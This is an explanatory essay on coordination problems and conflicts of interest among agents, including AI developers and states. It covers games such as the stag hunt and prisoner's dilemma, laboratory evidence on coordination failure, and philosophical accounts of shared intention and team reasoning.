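# Coordination problems among human and artificial agents: how a shared purpose can be established under competing incentives

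## What is a coordination problem, and how does it differ from a conflict of interest?

A coordination problem is a situation in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one stable outcome is possible. Drivers who meet on a narrow lane face one, as do companies choosing which plug to fit to a cable. The agents may want the same result and still miss it, because each has to guess what the others will do. In a conflict of interest, the agents want different results. The extreme case is a zero-sum game like poker, in which every chip one player wins comes from another, so the players have no common interest.

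Most important situations combine a coordination problem with a conflict of interest, and the proportions matter because the remedies differ. Drivers need a convention about which side of the road to use, but once they have one, it needs little enforcement. Fishing fleets that are emptying a shared sea have a harder problem, because each fleet profits from taking more fish whatever the others do, yet all of them end up with less than if they had all held back. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's incentives lead the group to an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Some collective action problems are also coordination problems, and these are usually easier to solve.

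An agent here is anything whose choices can be described by a ranking of outcomes. In AI, this includes companies, states and software as well as people. Developers train AI models, and frontier developers train the most capable ones. Deployers use a model in a product or for a task. States make rules for developers and deployers, and compete with one another. Users choose which products to rely on and what to ask of them. AI agents are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called their principal. Treating a company or a state as one agent is a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that conflicts within corporations and governments are often public.

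### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that outcome, all things considered. It need not reflect money or self-interest, so two charities with different ideas of the good can conflict just as two firms can.

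Driving is about the simplest example. In this table and all those below, each cell gives the payoff to the player choosing the row, then the payoff to the player choosing the column.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If both drivers keep left, a driver who switches to the right reduces their payoff from 1 to 0, so "both left" is an equilibrium. "Both right" is another for the same reason. The two outcomes in which the drivers choose different sides are not equilibria, because either driver would gain by switching. Neither driver prefers one side to the other, so their only difficulty is choosing the same one. An option that stands out to everyone (a focal point) can be enough to solve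 this, especially when the players have common knowledge of it, each knowing that the others know.

The battle of the sexes, a game R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957, adds a little conflict of interest to a coordination problem. A couple want to spend the evening together. He would rather see a prize fight and she would rather see a ballet, but each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own alone.

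| | She goes to the fight | She goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **He goes to the fight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **He goes to the ballet** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Again both matched cells are equilibria, but now each player has a favourite. Two firms are in the same position if they need a common technical standard but each owns a different candidate for it. If neither player can tell who will give way, the game has a further equilibrium in which both choose at random. Each goes to their favourite event with probability 3/5, so they miss each other 13 times in 25 and average 1.2 each. That is less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's choice. If they let one coin toss decide for both, they always meet and average 2.5 each.

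### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters can take a deer only if each man stays at his post, but a hare runs past one of them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms did much to revive discussion of the game, and the payoffs here, for two hunters, come from his *The Stag Hunt* (2001). A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

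| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria. Unlike the couple choosing an evening out, the hunters agree about which is better. But hunting stag is risky, because a hunter who does it alone gets nothing. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is then worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks his partner is 70% likely to hunt stag should hunt hare, and so should the partner if he thinks the same, although both would prefer to catch the stag together.

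Game theorists describe these opposing pulls with two terms from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and someone does better. "Stag, stag" is payoff dominant here. In a symmetric game with two options, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its option has the higher expected payoff for a player who has no idea what the other will do and so gives each option a probability of one half. At those odds, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare has 3, so "hare, hare" is risk dominant. If a hare were worth only 1, hunting stag would be better for any hunter more than 25% confident that his partner would do the same, and "stag, stag" would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

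In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier experiments on stag hunts and added one of their own, in which they varied the payoffs more systematically. Their subjects often failed to choose stag. They chose it more often in games where stag was risk dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. It therefore helps predict how people will play, but not reliably. People also bring expectations to the laboratory that the payoffs do not determine.

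Coordination also gets harder as the number of players grows. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, while a thousand people could hardly do it. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many hunters. Suppose the payoffs are the same as above and the hunt fails if even one hunter leaves his post. With ten hunters, each must believe there is more than a 3/4 chance that the other nine will all stay. If they decide independently, each must be about 97% reliable. With a thousand hunters, each must be about 99.97% reliable, so the hunt can fail even when nobody has a bad motive.

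### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. Keeping silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting, which means choosing what benefits oneself at the expense of the cooperative outcome.

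| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in either case, so it is the dominant strategy. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, so by the definition at the start this is a collective action problem but not a coordination problem.

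In the stag hunt, a player who becomes more confident that the other will cooperate has more reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player has more reason to defect. Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, the expected gain from defecting is therefore 1 + *p*, which rises with *p*. Reassurance, promises and good communication don't remove this conflict of interest unless they change the payoffs. The conflict is only partial, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Poker is not a dilemma because its players have no such shared preference.

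A small change in circumstances can turn a coordination problem into a conflict of interest, or the reverse. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowing boat, one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars and a hot dinner waiting across the lake. Either would row even if the other did nothing, and both prefer to row so as to get home sooner, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. Each then wants to row if and only if the other does, which makes the situation a stag hunt. If they return to the first boat but no dinner is waiting, each would rather sit still while the other rows, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The men have the same characters in all three cases. An observer who saw only that the boat was not moving could not tell which game they were playing, and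 so would not know whether they needed encouragement or a different arrangement of seats and oars.

### What repetition changes

Rivals usually meet more than once. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. The weight can represent either impatience (called discounting) or the probability that there will be a next round, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

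Now let one player follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, and from then on defect for ever. The other player can go on cooperating and collect 3 in every round, or cheat, collect 5 once and then 1 in every round after that. In total, these are worth

- cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)
- cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the drop from the best payoff to the punishment payoff. Milder punishment makes cooperation harder to sustain. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, the weight on the next round would have to be at least 2/3.

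The derivation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players know there will be exactly a hundred rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the hundredth. Cooperating in the ninety-ninth then can't win cooperation in the next, so they have no reason to do it there either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely follow this reasoning all the way back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

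Two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only cooperator. Here are the total payoffs of the two strategies when δ is 3/4.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. Skyrms made the same conversion with slightly different payoffs and a 0.6 chance of another round. He concluded that the prospect of future dealings replaces the problem of cooperation with another problem, in which the players need trust, rather than solving it.

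Grim trigger requires less trust in the other player when future payoffs carry more weight. At δ = 1/2, the minimum for an equilibrium, it is the better choice only for a player who is certain that the other is using it too. The required confidence falls to 50% at δ = 0.6, the point at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, then to 20% at δ = 3/4 and about 6% at δ = 0.9.

Considerable evidence supports these thresholds. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 experimental papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Each subject played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and each match ended at random with a probability that the subjects knew. By the seventh match, 14% of subjects opened by cooperating in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% where it could. When the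 games were sorted by risk dominance instead, 16% opened by cooperating where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56% where it was. By the fifteenth match, these figures were 20% and 63%. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as in a game played once. Even in some games where it was risk dominant, a large share of subjects still defected. Cooperation became common only where it was the better choice even for a player who was quite doubtful that the other would cooperate. These results come from pairs of people who played for small sums and saw each other's past moves perfectly, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to companies or states, though the ordering is more likely to carry over.

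### The folk theorem and the return of bargaining

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are only two of the equilibria of a repeated game. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize that payoff. In the dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so patient players can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives both of them more than 1 on average.

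Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be unfair. Suppose that Bob cooperates in every round while Alice defects in every third, and that Alice threatens to defect for ever if Bob objects. Alice averages 3⅔ and Bob averages 2. Bob does worse than under full cooperation but better than in a permanent feud, so he has reason to accept the arrangement. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* works through a similar case and concludes that once cooperation is possible, the players still have to agree on which form it takes. Different forms favour different players, as in the battle of the sexes. If each player uses a grim trigger to enforce terms that the other will not accept, they can end up defecting for ever even though both would prefer a deal.

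Real parties are rarely symmetrical. They differ in size, in how much they give up by showing restraint, and in how long they can wait, and each can usually name a principle of fairness that suits it. So even when repetition seems to have resolved a conflict of interest, the conflict continues as a disagreement over the terms of cooperation. This problem may look contrived in the basic prisoner's dilemma, where the parties are symmetrical and "both cooperate" is obviously the fair answer.

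Grim trigger also leads to worse outcomes than necessary, because a single defection, even a mistake or an experiment, ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, punishes a defection but resumes cooperating once the other player does. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who knew the results of the first. No strategy is best against every possible opponent, but in the first tournament the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

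### Turning a dilemma into a stag hunt

An outside penalty can change the game, as repetition can, and its effect is simpler to calculate. Suppose a regulator, a contract or a trade association imposes a penalty of 3 on any player who defects against a cooperator. That player's payoff falls from 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
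| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player now does better to cooperate if the other cooperates (getting 3 instead of 2), but still does better to defect if the other defects (getting 1 instead of 0). The dilemma has become a stag hunt, and a player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

The penalty changes what is needed to get the players to cooperate. Before it, each player wanted to cheat even a partner it trusted completely, so only a change in the incentives could help. Now no player wants to cheat a cooperator, and those who still defect do so because they fear the other player will. Inspections, a visible first step or a public record of who has complied might reassure them. In the original game, these measures would have helped only as a way to catch and punish cheats.

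The effect of the penalty depends on its size, how reliably it is enforced, and who is subject to it. A penalty below 2 leaves the dilemma in place. Raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the confidence a player needs in the other's cooperation from one half to one third. If inspectors catch only some cheats, players will discount the penalty, and a nominal 3 will remove the dilemma only if the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. If every defector lost 3, even when both defected, mutual defection would be worth −2 and cooperation would dominate, so neither player would need to trust the other. But this requires an authority able to punish all parties at once, which rivals, especially states, often lack.

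The forum post claims that most real dilemmas are already stag hunts, because the parties meet repeatedly, have reputations to lose, can sign enforceable contracts, or know a good deal about how the others reason (in the extreme case, computer programs could read each other's code). One reader tested the claim on five textbook examples. In the reader's judgment, climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race all involve several possible deals that favour different parties. Doping in sport fitted less directly, since athletes do face a dilemma but can negotiate over an agency to police it. Advertising by rival firms remained a prisoner's dilemma, chiefly because the law restricts what competitors may say to each other. Five examples judged by one reader are too few to show that most dilemmas are stag hunts, but the advertising case suggests that repeated interaction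 may not be enough when the parties have no means of reaching an agreement.

In some large groups, a member who defects merely enjoys what the others provide, like a resident who skips the clean-up of a shared lake. In others, as the philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out, a lone defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is disarmament, where everyone gains if all disarm, but a single holdout can subjugate the rest. A party to such an agreement may be sincere and still refuse to act until it can check on the others. How much cooperation is possible depends heavily on the setting. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of cooperation in large populations and emphasizes who interacts with whom, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

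## Why do agents who want the same outcome sometimes miss it?

Two friends who lose each other in a crowd both want to meet, but each has to guess where the other will wait. If they choose different places, game theorists call the result a coordination failure. They also use the term when players settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the first kind of failure in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had no way to arrange a time or place beforehand. Any spot would do as long as both people picked it, but two people choosing at random would almost never meet. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. The booth is a good choice only because the other person is likely to think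 of it too, which makes it a focal point.

What stands out depends on what people have in common. In Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling explained that many of the people he asked to pick a meeting place in New York were Yale students, at a time when most students in New England attended men's or women's colleges. Couples often met in New York, and their trains all ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never named the station. Schelling first had the idea on a drive across the country, after he and two friends lost one another in San Antonio. Each privately worked out where he would go if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office, because they had arranged for their mothers to write to them at post offices along the route.

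Focal points also help people who disagree about which outcome is best. Schelling asked pairs of people to write down separate claims to $100, which they would receive only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, including $80 and $20, but 36 of 40 people claimed $50. He thought open negotiations work partly in the same way, since the parties need some outcome at which each expects the other to stop. But focal points are much easier to recognize afterwards than to predict, and the idea helps little when different options stand out to different people.

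### Conventions

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work to explain how a common practice can persist even if nobody ever agreed to it. By his definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following is true in almost every instance:

1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
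3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first regularity, and almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to it if almost everyone did.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population.

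British drivers keep left and expect one another to do so. They all want to avoid collisions, so each wants the next driver to keep left too, but would want the next driver to keep right if everyone else did. A convention like this is arbitrary in that another one would also work, so eating is not a convention, because a population has no workable alternative to it. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is not a convention either, because each defector would prefer that the other player cooperate.

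Precedent keeps a convention going. People conform because they expect others to, and they expect it because others conformed last time. This can also preserve a bad convention, since nobody gains by being the first to leave it.

### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

A fact can be known to everyone without being common knowledge. It is first-order mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, second-order if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, and it is common knowledge if this holds at every order. If a host privately tells each of ten guests that dinner is at eight, they have first-order knowledge, but no guest can be sure that the others have heard. If she announces it to the whole room, each guest sees the others hear it, and sees them seeing this, so the single announcement makes the time common knowledge.

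*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which the higher orders of knowledge decide the outcome. In this simplified version, with payoffs chosen for illustration, Ann and Bob can each act or stay put. A player who stays put always gets 0. On a good day, each gets 1 if both act, but a player who acts alone loses 2. On a bad day, anyone who acts loses 2. At most half of all days are good. If the other player acts with probability *p* on a good day, acting is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3.

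Ann can see whether the day is good, but Bob cannot. On a good day, her computer automatically sends his a message, his sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so on average the computers send a hundred before they stop. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer sent, and decide what to do.

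- On a bad day, Ann stays put.
- If Bob's computer has received nothing, the day is almost certainly bad, so he stays put too.
- If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message failed (a 1% chance) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation failed (99% of 1%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case Bob is staying put. He is therefore less than 50% likely to act. Ann needs more than two thirds, so she stays put.
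- If Bob's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, either the confirmation failed, which leaves Ann in the position just described, or her next message did. The odds are the same as before, so Bob stays put.

The same argument applies at every higher message count. After a hundred messages, Ann and Bob both know that the day is good, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still stay put. A more reliable network makes no difference as long as each message has some chance of failing. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and more players.

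The argument depends on both players carrying the reasoning through every step and expecting each other to do the same. It also depends on the payoffs. If acting alone lost her only 0.5, Ann would need to be only one-third confident that Bob would act, and she could act after a single unanswered message. The confirmations also make coordination harder. If Ann's computer sent one message and Bob's were not set up to reply, she could act on every good day, 99% sure that he had received it, and he could act whenever it arrived. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* makes a related point with a mediator who informs both players on equal terms. Joint action is then possible if messages fail rarely enough, which with the payoffs above means less than a third of the time.

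Real people often coordinate in such situations because few of them follow an argument through dozens of steps or expect others to. Similarly, few players in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma reason back from the last round to the first. Most people consider the matter settled after two or three confirmations. They can also often avoid the problem by talking face to face.

### The minimum-effort experiments

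Much more ordinary doubts can also defeat a group. In the experiments that John van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each member of a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as a level of effort. Each then earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the player's own number).

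Everyone earns $1.30 if all the players choose 7 and $0.70 if they all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if all the players choose it, and they all agree that 7 is the best. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment, in which the lowest choice limits how much everyone can earn.

Groups of 14 to 16 people played the game repeatedly without talking. In all seven groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. Roberto Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) combined these results with those of similar experiments to compare groups of different sizes in the fifth round.

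| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

As in a stag hunt with many hunters, each player needs more confidence in every other player as the group grows. If the others will each choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. If they choose independently, a player with one partner must be more than 50% sure of that partner, while a player in a group of 16 must be about 95% sure of each of the other fifteen. Once one cautious player chooses a low number, everyone who chose a higher number loses money and has a reason to choose a lower one next time.

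The players understood which outcome was best. *When and Why?*, a 2006 survey of this literature by Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann, describes a variation in which van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a higher number than the lowest in the group. Choices soon rose to 7. When the cost returned, the same people went back to choosing the lowest numbers, despite their recent success. Pairs also did badly when they changed partners every round.

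### What restores high effort

Weber argued that large organizations manage to coordinate, while large groups in the laboratory never do, because most organizations start small. He used the same game, with every payoff 40 cents lower, and began with five groups of 12. The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. In twelve other sessions he started with two people and gradually added the rest, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine of these sessions, newcomers could see the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of the nine groups stayed at 7 until they had 12 members, three had dropped to 1 by then, and the other three were in between. In the three sessions where newcomers knew nothing of the group's past, the lowest choice was 1 by the time there were eight members.

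The contrast with the groups that started large is striking, but the sample is small, and a test that counts each group only once gives a p-value of about 0.1. In a companion experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide how fast their groups should grow. All four expanded too fast, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and brought groups of 12 to effort levels of 6 and 7. People can also manage growth without anyone in charge. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the game that rewarded larger groups and let groups merge and members leave. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most of the communities.

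Letting players communicate before they choose is a quicker remedy. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) gave groups of nine the 1990 payoffs. Before each round, every player could send a number from 1 to 7 to signal their intended choice, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. The messages were free and players didn't have to follow them, but groups that could send them coordinated better on 7 than groups that couldn't.

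Whether one or both players should send messages depends on the game. *Communication in Games*, Marina Agranov's review of such experiments, reports that players in a battle of the sexes coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both could announce their intentions and 95% when only one could. A single announcement settles which outcome to aim for, but when both players speak, each may announce their own favourite. Two-way messages can work better in a stag hunt, where the players agree on the aim but both need reassurance that the other will cooperate. In one early experiment, two-way messages eliminated coordination failure and one-way messages did not. Later studies complicate this result, since Agranov finds that one-way messages are highly effective across stag hunts and that two-way messages have more variable results.

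The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that such promises should always be given much weight. In the stag hunt of the previous section, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to lie. If he instead caught more hare when his partner was away hunting stag, he would promise to hunt stag whether he meant it or not, and the promise would carry no information. Devetag and Ortmann cite experiments in which messages helped less when the payoffs had this form.

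Even charging people to take part can help. *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer (1996), reports that groups which had settled on poor equilibria moved to better ones when they had to pay a fee to play. In the 1990 game, for example, a $1 fee would turn the $0.70 from the worst equilibrium into a loss of $0.30, and only a common choice of 5 or more would leave a profit. Coordination improved even when the fee was compulsory, so that paying it did not reveal, as paying an optional fee would, that a player expected to earn it back. Cachon and Camerer concluded that people expect one another to avoid a certain loss. An auction can have a similar effect. *The Efficiency-Enhancing Effect of Auctioning the Right to Play*, by Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta (1998), models experiments in which players bid for places in a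 coordination game. The price rose to a level that players could recover only in the best equilibrium, which they then reached.

### Reducing doubt about others

Groups held back by doubt should make their announcements in public, where everyone can see that everyone else has heard. Parties who are assured privately may all learn the same facts and still be unsure what the others have been told. It also makes sense to start with a few parties who already trust one another, and to show newcomers the record before they join.

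Agents also coordinate better when they can see each other's first moves, particularly if they will meet again. Devetag and Ortmann describe a stag hunt in which 60% of players took the risky option in the first round when they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when partners changed. Someone with a lasting partner can accept a loss in one round to show what they intend to do in the next. Coordination is also easier when a project can succeed even if a few people hold back. If payoffs depend on the median choice in a group instead of the lowest, one person's caution doesn't harm the rest.

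Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because people in ordinary life can usually talk and watch what others do. That may be too optimistic about large groups that are already failing to coordinate, which Weber's method does not help, or about rivals who hide their actions from one another. All these remedies also assume that each party would cooperate if it were sure the others would, which is not true of players in a prisoner's dilemma.

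## What does it take to share a purpose and not merely match each other's behaviour?

People can behave identically without acting together. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, each only trying to stay dry. A dance company might perform the same movements, but the dancers would be acting together. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If one dancer falls, the others have a reason to adjust, while someone running from the rain can carry on when another runner falls.

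Accurate mutual expectations aren't enough for a shared purpose either. Gold and Sugden (2007) describe two people in *Theories of Team Agency* who repeatedly compete for something valuable. One always demands all of it and the other always backs down, because a fight would be worse for both. Each predicts the other correctly and neither would gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But they are hardly pursuing an aim together. Philosophers have tried to explain what is missing in terms of the parties' intentions, their commitments to each other and the way they reason.

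### Intentions that interlock

Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* sets out, two neighbours share an intention to paint a house if

1. each intends that they paint it together, and not only that he does his own part;
2. each intends this to happen through the other's intention as well as his own, with plans that mesh;
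3. each responds to what the other does and plans as the work goes on;
4. all this is common knowledge between them.

Plans mesh if the parties can carry them all out. If one neighbour plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it together. To share one, they need plans that mesh because each is ready to adjust to the other. Their motives can still differ, just as legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons for it unacceptable.

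David Velleman objected that people can intend only what is up to them. Someone who intends that he and his neighbour paint the house together seems to be deciding for the neighbour, and then the activity isn't shared. Bratman replied that people can intend things that depend on matters outside their control, as long as they can reasonably predict those matters. If the forecast is good, someone can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing. Likewise, he can intend that he and his neighbour paint the house together if he has good reason to expect the neighbour to join in. This reply works well for partners with a history but less well for parties who distrust each other, because they lack the confidence it requires.

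Bratman limited his account to small groups without a boss. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), he includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Smith (2014) notes that Bratman's later book also leaves out groups that belong to a legal institution or whose members come and go.

### Commitments that no party can cancel alone

Margaret Gilbert thinks that intentions, however well they interlock, leave out what the parties owe each other. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that he has an obligation to her that he doesn't have to a passer-by. Gilbert traces this obligation to a joint commitment, which people form by openly expressing their readiness to act together. An exchange as short as "Want to?" and "Sure"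 can be enough. After that, neither can cancel or change the commitment without the other's agreement, whereas someone who privately resolves to take a walk every morning can drop the plan whenever they like.

In Bratman's counterexample, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together. The raid is wrong, so the plunderer can't be obliged to do his share of it, yet the two are clearly acting together. Where partners do have obligations, Bratman thinks they come from the ordinary moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created. Gilbert replied that she means a non-moral kind of obligation, which each participant owes to the others even if they forced him to join.

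Many philosophers still find it implausible that no party to a joint commitment may leave without the others' consent. *Shared Agency* suggests that Margaret Gilbert's account might win more support if it allowed people to withdraw on their own. *Intuitions about joint commitment* presented controlled scenarios to a large sample of people without training in philosophy. Their answers hinted at a link between commitment and joint action but gave no evidence that commitment is essential. Even if it isn't, a joint commitment gives each party grounds for complaint if the other withdraws without agreement, which could matter a good deal to rivals.

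### Asking what "we" should do

Standard game theory has trouble explaining how people make even easy joint choices. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players have no conflict of interest and both do best at High-High, but each one's best choice depends on what the other will do. If a player thinks the other will choose High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is the best reply if *p* is above 1/3 and Low is the best reply if it is below. To find *p*, the player has to predict someone who is trying to predict the player. If both expect the same option, both should choose it, even if that option is Low. Gold and Sugden point out that the players can't escape this circle even if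 they are perfectly rational and their rationality is common knowledge. A player who thought the other was tossing a coin would choose High, but nothing in the game implies that a rational player tosses coins. High-High is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but these properties don't prove that rational players must choose it.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others proposed that people in this position ask "what should we do?", which is easy to answer, instead of "what should I do?", which has no definite answer until a player can predict the other's choice. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions is best for the group, here High-High, and then does their part by choosing High. If both players know that they both think of themselves as a team, neither needs to make a separate guess about the other.

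According to *Testing team reasoning*, virtually everyone chose High in the few experiments on the game. This only weakly supports the theory, because most theories of imperfect reasoning also predict High. For example, a player who lazily assumes the other will choose at random would also pick High.

Team reasoning also differs from caring about the group. Gold and Sugden show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperators get 8 each, mutual defectors get 6 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players care only about the average payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8 to each of them, mutual defection 6 and a mismatch 5. This is a version of Hi-Lo. The players now want the same thing, but each still looks separately for a best reply, so both could still defect because each expects the other to.

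Ken Binmore considers team reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma a mistake. He argues that if the payoffs include everything the players care about, defecting is better whatever the other player does, and anyone who rationally cooperates must be playing a different game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs record what each player wants when acting as an individual, and that the same person may rank the outcomes differently when acting as a member of a team.

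Theorists disagree about what makes someone reason as a team member. Bacharach compared seeing a game from the team's perspective to seeing an ambiguous drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo normally prompts people to think in terms of "we", but the prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice that the other could double-cross her. He thought people can't simply choose to see a game this way, though one person can prompt another by saying something like "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert's account suggests that a public commitment creates the team. Sugden emphasized assurance, since his team reasoners act only if they have reason to believe that the others reason the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have done so. Past experience of cooperation can provide the assurance.

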